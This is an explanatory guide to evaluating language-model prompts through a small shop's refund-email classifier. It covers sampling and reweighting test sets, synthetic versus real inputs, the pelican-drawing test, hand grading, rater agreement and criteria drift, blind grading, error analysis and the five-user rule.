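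Leakage into training data is mainly a problem for benchmarks. Publishing a benchmark lets others examine it, as Desai and colleagues did with BBQ, but models now train on text from across the web, which may include the benchmark's questions or others very like them. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. When researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think this probably means that the models had trained on the old ones. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test, so that all are equally prepared. The shop has little need of this, because its customers' emails are private and unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

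Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking have a further weakness: adding other models can reverse the order of two models already ranked. Hardt traces this to the mathematics of voting. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the other, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2.00, so B takes the lead, although neither A's answers nor B's have changed. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt, he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

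The quick check's own faults are that it is tiny, depends on one person's reading, and has no outsider to catch mistakes. A colleague could help with the last two by marking the same 20 outputs without seeing the builder's verdicts. The builder would need more emails to make up for the small size.

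## Choosing the examples

A pass rate only describes emails like the ones in the test. If the 20 emails are a random draw from November's mail, 17 passes can be used to estimate how the prompt would do on all of that month's mail. If they come from a folder of complaints, 17 passes only show how it does on emails that end in complaints. The two spreadsheets would look alike, so the builder should note in each row where the email came from.

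Examples usually come from one of six sources:

| Source | What it is good for | Likely effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the builder makes up | Starting before any real mail exists | Too high if they are tidy, too low if they are deliberately tricky |
| Random draws from real mail | Estimating the true pass rate | None on average |
| Past failures | Checking that old mistakes stay fixed | Too low at first, then unpredictable |
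| Customer complaints | Finding mistakes that upset people | Too low, with unreported mistakes missing |
| A few emails from each group of similar ones | Seeing a wide variety | Either way, because rare groups count too much |
| Emails a language model writes | Variety before launch, or rare cases on demand | Either way, often too high |

### Random draws and reweighting

Items in published benchmarks are seldom chosen at random. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling (sorting the items into groups and drawing from each).

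Real requests are repetitive, so a test set drawn from them at random can be repetitive too. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a company platform where more than 200 internal applications send requests to language models, mostly by changing a few words in a template. The researchers compared ways of picking a test set from about 100,000 monthly queries. Random draws matched the real mix of applications almost exactly (a distance of 0.001, where 0 is a perfect match) but were full of near-duplicates. Repeatedly picking the request least like those already chosen gave far more variety but badly distorted the mix, with a distance of 0.683.

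As a compromise, they grouped requests by template and gave each group places in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. This gave slightly more variety than the second method, but the set was still far from the real mix, at a distance of 0.281, so a raw pass rate on such a set needs correcting.

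The correction is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose 10% of the shop's emails mention two orders. A random draw of 20 would contain two of them on average, and about one draw in eight would contain none. The builder wants to see more of them, so half of the 20 emails in the spreadsheet mention two orders. The first prompt fails on two of those ten and on one of the other ten, and the revised prompt fixes the two and changes nothing else:

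| | Two orders | Other emails | Raw pass rate | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 85% | 89% |
| Revised prompt | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% | 91% |

To reweight, the builder multiplies each group's pass rate by that group's share of real mail and adds the results. The first prompt scores 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 90% = 89%, and the revised one scores 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 90% = 91%. The ten-point improvement in the spreadsheet shrinks to about two points on real mail because the revision helps with a rare kind of email.

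The builder needs to know that two-order emails make up 10% of the total, but can estimate that share by skimming a few hundred emails without labelling any answers. Reweighting makes the result less precise. Each ordinary email now counts for nine percentage points and each two-order email for one, so the 20 emails give about as precise an estimate as 12 random ones. Each group also has to be a fair sample of its kind. If the builder picked the two-order emails because they looked hard, reweighting won't correct the bias.

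Once the software is in use, there are usually more records than anyone can read. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who wrote hamel.dev's guide, list five ways to choose traces for review (a trace is the full record of one use of a system, from the request to the answer):

- drawing them at random
- clustering similar ones and taking some from each cluster
- looking at extreme values, such as very slow responses
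- having a program flag likely failures
- following up negative feedback

They suggest starting near the top of this list and moving down as the builder learns what to look for. They also advise keeping some random traces in every batch, because a program that flags failures mostly selects the kinds it can already detect, and user feedback leaves out problems that users don't report.

### Inputs written by a model

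A builder with no real mail yet can ask a language model to write some. Husain and Shankar warn that simply asking for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones. They recommend first choosing a few ways in which inputs vary. For the shop, these might be the number of orders mentioned, the customer's mood and whether the customer wants a refund or only information. The builder writes 20 combinations by hand, has a model produce more, and then uses a separate prompt to turn each combination into an email. The builder can use these emails to find failures, but not to estimate how common those failures will be.

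Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured how much generated test questions can mislead. They were testing a university faculty's chatbot in Warsaw that finds pages that might answer a student's question. They used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 questions that students had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and included "Timetable?". Depending on the search method, the right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions.

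Relying on the generated questions would also have meant choosing the wrong search method. The method that scored highest on them did no better than the others on the students' questions and took about eight times as long as the fastest. More generated questions would not have helped, because random batches of only 165 already gave nearly the same score as the full set.

Even the 53% to 55% overstates how well the chatbot did. It covers only 165 of the students' questions, because the other 49% had no single page that answered them. Returning the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5%. The shop's builder can run a similar check by calculating the score for answering "yes" to every email. The students' questions came from a survey, so people may ask the finished chatbot different questions.

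Generated questions can also be too easy because they are too long. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports that smaller models answered overly long generated questions more accurately than questions written by people.

Generated examples can also make a system look worse than it is. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied search in Denmark's national encyclopedia, where a language model can rewrite or expand a query before the search, which takes extra time and money. Over 90% of generated queries seemed to need this step, but only 27.8% of real queries did. Real users typed queries like "Human anatomy", which ordinary keyword search handles well. The gap is probably smaller than this, because the 27.8% counts only queries for which the cheaper search found nothing. By that standard, judging from the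 paper's other results, roughly 40% of one generated set would have needed the step.

Testing a product that holds conversations requires someone to play the customer, and builders often give that job to a model too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information up front than the people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

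### Failures, complaints and balance

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 real failures. A team with a live product can look for them in its bug tracker and support queue.

A set of past failures is good at catching regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives an example from a set of 30 cases built up from hand-written ones. Each case checked whether a model answered from supplied documents and cited them properly. Adding some general-purpose rules to the prompt cut one small model's passes from 26 to 9. That drop is enough to show that the rules did harm there, even if the cases aren't a representative sample. Commey adds that these sets are too small to estimate reliability in use, but a larger set might not fix this, since 3,000 hand-written cases could be just as unlike the real traffic.

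A set made entirely of failures also can't measure the prompt's overall pass rate, because the first pass rate on the set is zero whether the prompt gets 60% of real emails right or 99%. Suppose the true pass rate is 95%, and the builder collects 30 typical failures and edits the prompt until 27 of them pass. If the edits broke nothing, the true pass rate is now about 99.5%. If they also broke 6% of the emails that used to work, it has fallen to about 93.8%. The score on the failure set is 27 out of 30 in both cases. Some of the 27 may not be fixes, because an email the model gets right only some of the time can fail when the builder collects it and pass on the next run.

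Tests built from user complaints reflect how users word their requests, but not how common each kind of case is. Anthropic says that turning user-reported failures into tests ensures that the set reflects actual usage, but its own guide describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed toward severe problems. A customer whose refund request the software missed will write again, while someone who gets a refund without asking for one may well keep quiet. A set built from the shop's complaints would therefore consist almost entirely of missed requests, and the builder could pass most of it by changing the prompt so that the model answers "yes" more often.

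Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when deciding when Claude should search the web. A model that searches for almost everything would score well on a set containing only questions that need a search. So the team included questions that need one, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The refund set should likewise contain plenty of emails that mention refunds without requesting one. Ten of each is a sensible split for finding mistakes, and the builder can reweight the result if real mail has a different mix.

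Anthropic's other test of a good task is whether two experts, working separately, would give the same verdict on an output. The email "I'm sending this back" may fail this test, because one clerk might read it as a refund request and another as an exchange. Such an email adds noise to the count until the shop decides on the right answer. Deleting it would make the pass rate too high, since customers will keep writing emails like that. The shop could instead allow a third answer, "unclear", which sends the email to a clerk.

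### The pelican on a bicycle

A test set can be as small as one example. The best-known case is a joke by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who has given new models the same prompt since October 2024: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes a picture in text, as shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write one. Anyone can judge the result at a glance.

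Asking models to draw a pelican began as a joke, but for a while the more useful models generally drew the better pelicans. This stopped holding in April 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, preferred the drawing from a model small enough to run on a laptop to another model's, though he very much doubted that the laptop model was the more powerful or useful of the two. The test measures only how well a model draws, though its results can track general ability as long as the models differ in nearly everything.

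The pelican prompt is also famous, so AI companies could train their models on it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that he would catch them by trying other animals on other vehicles. When the laptop model won, he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and the model won again. He has now published the flamingo prompt, so he can't count on it being new to future models.

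Dylan Castillo ran the full version of this check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026). He combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, ran each prompt three times on seven models from different companies, and had another model rate the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. A model trained to draw the pelican should score higher on it than its other drawings would predict.

None clearly did. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company did on them than the average company, after adjusting for the difficulty of each combination. The largest boost for a pelican on a bicycle was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which could be due to chance. All 21 of these pelicans faced right, which could be a sign of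 a memorised picture, but so did 81% of all the drawings with bicycles.

The check could have missed a moderate boost, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way. It compared each company with the average, so an equal boost for all seven would have shown up only in the raw rankings. It also can't show whether a company trained its model to draw SVGs in general or the model is just good at them. In one of the prompts, some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it, so "airplane" would have been a better word.

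Models recognize the test. *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 began its reasoning with "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". A model could learn to do this from the many web pages that discuss the test, without any special training.

Builders often have a favorite test example, such as an awkward email, that they try first on every new prompt. They can apply Castillo's method here too, by changing the order numbers, the product and the customer's tone one at a time and checking whether the prompt still works.

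### How a kept set ages

Even a well-chosen set gets less useful as the shop's mail and policies change. The shop may start selling gift cards, or it may decide that returns within a week no longer count as refunds, which would make some answers in the spreadsheet wrong. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. That is a lot for a small shop, but reading ten new emails a week would be enough to notice that customers are asking about gift cards.

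A set of examples also becomes less useful as models improve. Once a prompt passes every example, the set can still reveal a decline but can't show an improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests used short tasks and the model's gains were on longer ones, so it built a new set of tests.

When a model consistently passes an example, Anthropic would move that example into a regression set that the team runs continuously. Husain and Shankar would run it less often or retire it, especially if it needs an expensive grader. The shop can easily keep rerunning its 20 emails, since this costs almost nothing when a short program compares the answers.

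Changing the examples makes old and new scores hard to compare. If the shop adds ten gift-card emails and the score goes from 19 out of 20 to 24 out of 30, the prompt hasn't necessarily got worse. The builder can check by keeping a dated copy of the old set and running the current prompt on it. For tracking progress over longer periods, Husain and Shankar recommend business measures, such as how many customers leave.

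### Whether to write the tests first

Anthropic recommends what it calls eval-driven development, in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the software has it, then works until the software passes. Its main argument is that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret the edge cases differently, and writing a test forces them to decide. Anthropic also builds some features based on guesses about what models will be able to do in a few months, and tests written in advance show which guesses were right when a new model arrives.

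Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests before reading a model's outputs. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways to predict, so a team that writes its tests first will spend time on errors that never happen and miss real ones. They recommend reading real outputs first and writing tests for the errors found there. They make an exception for specific constraints where what counts as success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

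Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a test. Anthropic mostly means tasks with clear criteria for success, while Husain and Shankar mostly mean evaluators, which check for a particular kind of failure and can take a lot of work to build. The shop's builder could decide before running anything that "How long do refunds take?" is not a refund request, and put that email in the spreadsheet with its answer. But the builder could hardly have guessed that the model would pick the older of two order numbers, and writing an evaluator before seeing any failures would have wasted an afternoon on a program to detect mistakes the model never makes.

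Both sides argue from experience, and neither compares teams that wrote tests first with teams that didn't. The team behind Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, started with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users and added tests later. For a task as narrow as sorting refund emails, writing a dozen expected answers first takes a few minutes and is probably worth it. Husain and Shankar's advice matters more for products like the creative-writing assistant, where the designer may not know what she wants from a character until she has read some bad lines.

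## Judging outputs by hand

Once the builder has outputs for all 20 emails, somebody has to decide which are right. For most refund emails, this takes a glance at the answer column. It takes longer when a customer wants refunds for two orders and the output gives only one number, or when the output adds that the customer might accept an exchange. The builder needs a rule for such cases and often has to make one up while checking.

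### Pass or fail, marks and comparisons

A person can pass or fail each output, score it on a scale, or pick the better of two outputs for the same input.

In the hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar recommend judging outputs as pass or fail rather than scoring them from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Pass or fail makes them decide and is quicker. To track partial progress, Husain and Shankar would split the judgment into several pass-or-fail checks. The shop could have one column for the refund request and another for the order number. For the first prompt, the columns would show one misread request and two wrong order numbers.

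They also argue that a scale needs larger samples to detect a difference, but this depends on how consistently people use it. If marks were reliable and followed a bell curve, converting them to pass or fail at the midpoint would lose information, and the builder would have to read about 57% more outputs to detect the same small improvement.

Marks are often unreliable, though. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating of the one idea that appeared in both rounds rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance, but individual ratings moved a lot. A person's rating would have had to change by more than about 4.4 points to be good evidence that their opinion had changed. Research ideas are much harder to judge than order numbers,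 so the problem is probably worse for the designer who marks her characters' lines out of ten than for the shop.

Training raters can make their scores on a scale more consistent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters practised on five questions with pre-marked example answers covering the full range from 1 to 5. They had to agree with experts at least 80% of the time before they could start rating. That is a lot of preparation for a quick check, but it may be worth it when the degree of failure matters, since pass-or-fail marking counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous one as the same failure.

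Comparing two outputs doesn't require a fixed standard. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 practitioners set up automated graders, both to score outputs singly and to compare them. They preferred single scoring when they wanted clarity and control, and comparison when the criteria were subjective. Two prompts need only one comparison per email, but comparing every pair among ten prompts would take 45. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better prompt is good enough for the shop to switch on.

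### One judge or several

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend a "benevolent dictator", one person who knows the field and has the final say on quality. This avoids conflicting labels and long debates. They accept that a company working in several countries may need more judges. At the shop, the clerk who handles refunds might be a better choice for this role than the builder.

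Even so, a second judge can show where the rules are unclear. Suppose the builder and the clerk separately label the first prompt's 20 outputs:

| | Clerk passes | Clerk fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder passes | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Builder fails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Both people pass 17 of the 20 emails, but they disagree about two. They agree on the other 18, or 90%. Much of that agreement could be luck, because both pass nearly everything. If each had passed 17 emails at random, they would agree on 74.5% of the emails on average, both passing 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85) and both failing 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15).

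Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two judges, uses the same scale. Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each person had passed ten emails and failed ten, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, because chance agreement would be 50%. Kappa is also unstable in a set this small. If the clerk had passed one of the two outputs that both people failed, kappa would drop from 0.61 to 0.32.

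The two disputed emails are therefore more useful to the builder than the kappa. Husain and Shankar suggest asking which part of the rules caused each disagreement and what rule would settle similar cases. If the dispute was over "I'm sending this back", the shop could count this as a refund request unless the customer mentions an exchange. The judges then relabel any emails that the new rule affects. If they still disagree, the expert decides and writes down why.

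One expert may overlook things that customers care about. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used their services what a good answer from a model should contain. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, while the lay users cared more about plain language and layout. An expert who decides alone can still ask a few customers before settling the rules for judging outputs.

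### Where the term "criteria drift" comes from

One person's rules can also change without any disagreement with someone else. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), having noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automated graders. Shreya Shankar also co-wrote the hamel.dev guide.

In EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the user's prompt and proposes criteria in plain English, which the user can edit or delete. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a grader model. While the tool runs these checks, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's marks and reports how closely the two agree.

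The researchers recruited nine people through a Twitter post, all with experience building software on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud throughout. The dataset had 100 tweets, and the prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and write a sentence about each, without extracting hashtags. Two participants started by grading five to ten outputs, and the other seven started with the criteria.

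Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output in which the model picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" after noticing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and becoming unsure what the rule about hashtags should be.

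Several participants went back to change earlier grades, while one twice failed an output just to be consistent with them. A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another objected to plain pass or fail grades because some criteria can fail now and then while others "must absolutely pass".

Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants changed them in response to particular outputs and new outputs keep coming. That seems plausible, but 40 minutes is too short to test it. Most participants were also grading outputs from somebody else's prompt, so some of the drift may have come from working out what the task was. The study is good evidence that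 criteria drift happens, but it tells us little about how large the drift is for a builder who knows the product well.

In the later study by Ashktorab and colleagues, practitioners changed their verdicts as well as their criteria. Husain and Shankar now advise against writing a detailed list of criteria before reading any outputs, because reviewers may concentrate on the list and miss problems that aren't on it.

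### Better criteria, or criteria that fit the outputs

Judges who change their criteria after reading outputs may have learned something, or may only have got used to what the model does. Szymanski and colleagues examined this by having participants write criteria twice, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading answers from three models.

Some of the changes to the criteria were clearly improvements. One dietitian saw an answer that recommended diets she considered harmful, and added a rule against them. Other changes reflected whatever the answers happened to contain. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should say right away whether a product is ideal. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. New or revised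 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, possibly because seeing the answers had narrowed the dietitians' attention.

The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely to do well on other data. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and review the outputs slowly later. This conflicts with Husain and Shankar's advice to read outputs first. Both sides can cite how teachers mark. Szymanski and colleagues point out that teachers write their marking schemes before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers revise those schemes as they mark. Neither study tested which order leads to better verdicts.

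The shop's builder can write down the obvious rules first and add others later, testing each new rule on outputs that didn't suggest it, preferably from a different model. It also helps to ask why the rules are changing. "The clerk needs both order numbers" would apply to any model, while "The model rarely manages both" is a reason to fix the prompt.

### Relabelling the first 20 outputs

If the builder's standard changed between the two counts, the scores of 17 and 19 aren't comparable. One of the first prompt's three failures was the email asking how long refunds take. Suppose the builder has since decided that either answer is acceptable for such emails, because a clerk will reply anyway. The first prompt would score 18 by that standard, and the improvement would be one point instead of two.

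Drift can also hide an improvement. Suppose two of the 17 passes were for customers who wanted two refunds, and the output gave only one order number. If the builder now requires both numbers, those two passes become failures. If the revised prompt's outputs include both, the fair comparison is 15 passes for the old prompt against 19 for the revised one.

Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the researchers' first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The tuning seemed to help, but the gains disappeared once the team corrected for how the ratings of the repeated idea had changed.

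Standards can also drift over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models whose versions had not changed. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among returning voters too, and controlling for the kind of prompt made little difference. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. It is unclear from the votes whether people wanted more or just read more carefully.

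These voters got harsher, while the two people with the proper-noun rule got more lenient, so the builder can't correct for drift by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The remedy is to keep the first prompt's outputs and relabel them alongside the new ones, using the current rules. Rerunning the first prompt would be a mistake because its outputs might change too.

Chen and colleagues tested a large-scale version of this remedy. They used votes on other models to estimate each month's drift, then subtracted it from the votes on a given model. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference, and the shop's saved outputs are such pairs.

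### Grading your own prompt

The builder has just spent an hour revising the prompt and wants it to be better, so knowing which prompt produced a borderline output can influence the verdict. A single generous verdict would account for half the rise from 17 to 19.

Experiments on expectations suggest that this risk is real. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people did three tasks with a language model, such as writing a message to an employer. Some first read a page describing a better model than the one they would use, and others read a page describing a worse one. Before starting, the first group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the second at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description.

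Two older experiments with word puzzles, reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), had similar results. Telling people that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty for them changed their opinions but did not significantly affect their error rates. In all these experiments, people gave general impressions of a system they had not built. None measured how much builders favour their own prompts when marking single outputs against a right answer, and that effect could be larger or smaller.

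Another danger is that a wrong answer can read well. "Yes, 48231" looks as good as "Yes, 48213". According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers confused correctness with other qualities, such as depth. Over two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. The builder can guard against this by filling in the answer column before reading any outputs and by having a program compare the order numbers.

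Blind grading deals with the builder's hopes. It takes a few extra minutes:

1. Put all 40 outputs in one sheet, each with its email and the right answer, and number the rows.
2. Move the column that says which prompt produced each output to another file.
3. Shuffle the rows and label them all in one sitting, with a short reason for each failure or close call.
4. Match the row numbers to the prompts and count.

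If both prompts gave the same answer to an email, the judge can grade it once. Shuffling the outputs also helps with criteria drift, because any change in the judge's standards during the sitting should affect both prompts about equally. Hiding the names would not be enough for that, since voters on Chatbot Arena also didn't know which models they were judging.

Blinding is rarely perfect. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a comparison of human and machine interpreters, acknowledges that experienced raters could probably recognise some of the weaker machines' output. To limit the resulting bias, the researchers mixed human and machine transcripts in each batch and used detailed scoring rules. The builder may likewise recognise phrasing that comes from the revised prompt, or remember an email from the first reading.

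A colleague who didn't write the prompt is harder to bias. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two people who had no part in the experiments scored the same 180 responses, each in a different shuffled order, without knowing which model or setting had produced them. A third blinded person settled the 17 responses on which their scores differed by three points or more. At the shop, the clerk could label the shuffled sheet alone, and the builder would need to discuss only the borderline cases.

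Written reasons make labels easier to check later, though they don't guarantee that the labels are right. In *Plausibility as Failure*, the evaluators' early explanations were often superficial and sometimes contradicted the scores they had given. If the builder fails one output for "extra text after the order number" but passes another with the same flaw, anyone reading the sheet can see that at least one of the two labels needs another look.

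## Reading outputs to find kinds of failure

The reasons a judge writes beside failed outputs can also help the builder decide what to fix. Practitioners call reading outputs for this purpose "error analysis." It produces a list of the ways a prompt goes wrong, and a small sample is usually better for making that list than for measuring how often each failure happens. For example, one email is enough to show that the model sometimes returns a tracking number instead of an order number, but the builder would need hundreds to tell whether it does so 1% or 3% of the time.

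### From notes to failure types

Husain and Shankar call error analysis the most important activity in evaluation, and the current version of the hamel.dev guide teaches it in four steps. The builder first collects about 100 varied traces. Someone who knows the field then reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-form note on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. Next, the reader groups similar notes into failure types and counts each group. Finally, the reader continues through the other traces until new ones no longer add or change failure types.

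Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. The notes should also cover faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing feature, and leave the causes for later. A language model can help group the notes. After the first 30 traces, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, which the reader accepts or rejects. Husain and Shankar keep the agent out of the first 30 because its guesses could bias the reader.

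Suppose the shop's builder had done this before changing the first prompt, by running it on 100 random emails and reading every output. The prompt gets 88 right, and the builder writes a note on each of the other 12:

| Note | Failure type |
|---|---|
| Asks how long refunds take; output is "yes" | Refund mentioned, not requested |
| Output gives the older of two order numbers | Older order |
| Thanks the shop for a refund; output is "yes" | Refund mentioned, not requested |
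| Asks whether the shop refunds sale items; output is "yes" | Refund mentioned, not requested |
| Output gives the tracking number | Tracking number |
| Output takes the order number from an old message quoted below the new one | Older order |
| Wants refunds for two orders; output gives one number | Second refund missing |
| "Please reverse the charge"; output is "no" | Request missed |
| Asks about the refund policy before buying; output is "yes" | Refund mentioned, not requested |
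| Older of two order numbers again | Older order |
| Order number is in an attached photo; output has no number | Number in a photo |
| Mentions a friend's slow refund; output is "yes" | Refund mentioned, not requested |

The original 20 emails had already revealed the two most common types of failure, but in misleading proportions. Two of the three failures in those emails involved an older order, compared with three of these 12. The most common type, with five notes, is now a refund that the customer mentions but doesn't request. The other four types have one note each, and the two sentences the builder added to the prompt don't address any of them.

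Both the counts and the harm each failure causes help the builder decide what to fix first. A wrong "yes" may waste only a minute of a clerk's time, while a missed request may leave a customer waiting for weeks. The photo failure may need a fix outside the prompt, because no change to the prompt will help if the software never passes attachments to the model. That would be a small example of the results-actionability gap that van der Maden and colleagues describe.

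### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a failure affects a share p of all emails. One random email avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n random emails all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the failure appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| How common the failure is | 20 emails | 30 emails | 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of emails | 88% | 96% | over 99.9% |
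| 5% | 64% | 79% | 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 45% | 87% |
| 1% | 18% | 26% | 63% |

Thirty emails will probably reveal a failure that affects 5% of the mail but miss one that affects 1%. The builder would need to read 299 emails for a 95% chance of seeing the 1% failure. If ten different failures each affect 1% of the mail, 100 emails will reveal about six of them on average.

The same 30 emails are too few to measure the rate of the 5% failure well. They will contain no cases 21% of the time, one case 34% of the time, two cases 26% of the time, and three or more 19% of the time. The builder would therefore estimate the rate at 0%, 3%, 7%, or at least 10%. A single case is still enough for the builder to add the failure to the list.

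### The five-user rule

The formula has long been used in usability testing, where researchers watch people use a program and note where they get stuck. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to five user tests and six studies in which evaluators inspected an interface. They assumed that an interface has N problems and one person reveals an average problem with probability λ. After i people, the number of different problems found should be N(1 − (1 − λ)^i). The curve fitted most of the studies very well, but λ varied from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31.

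Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, used the mean λ to argue for the now-famous rule that five users find about 85% of the problems (1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84). With the lowest λ in the 1993 data, five users would find only 47%, and with the highest, 99%.

Even when the average is right, a particular group of five may do much worse. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

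The rule also treats all problems as equally easy to find. Suppose half of them each affect 61% of users and the other half each affect 1%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find only about 52% of the problems, nearly all of them from the first half. According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, the rule means that five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, given the tasks in the test.

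A prompt that already gets most emails right has few common failures. A sample of five emails would reveal a failure that affects 5% of emails only 23% of the time, so five is too few for the shop.

Nielsen's reason for keeping tests small is more useful. He argued that someone who can afford 15 users should run three tests of five and redesign the product after each, because a fix may not work or may cause a new problem. The shop's builder could read 30 emails, edit the prompt, and read 30 new ones. A failure that the edits don't affect is as likely to turn up in three batches of 30 as in one batch of 90, and the later batches can also reveal failures that the edits introduced.

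Nielsen did want more users when a product serves very different groups, such as children and parents. A shop that sells to both individuals and businesses should read emails from both.

The formula also assumes that the reader notices every failure. Nielsen and Landauer point out that to find a problem, a user has to run into it and the experimenter has to recognise it. If the shop's builder notices only four in five failures, the chance of spotting the failure that affects 5% of emails in a sample of 30 falls from 79% to 71%.

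### Estimating what is still unseen

The discovery formula requires the failure's rate, which the builder can't know for a type that hasn't appeared yet. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953, doesn't need that rate. The builder divides the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of failures found so far. The result estimates the share of future failures that will be of an unseen type.

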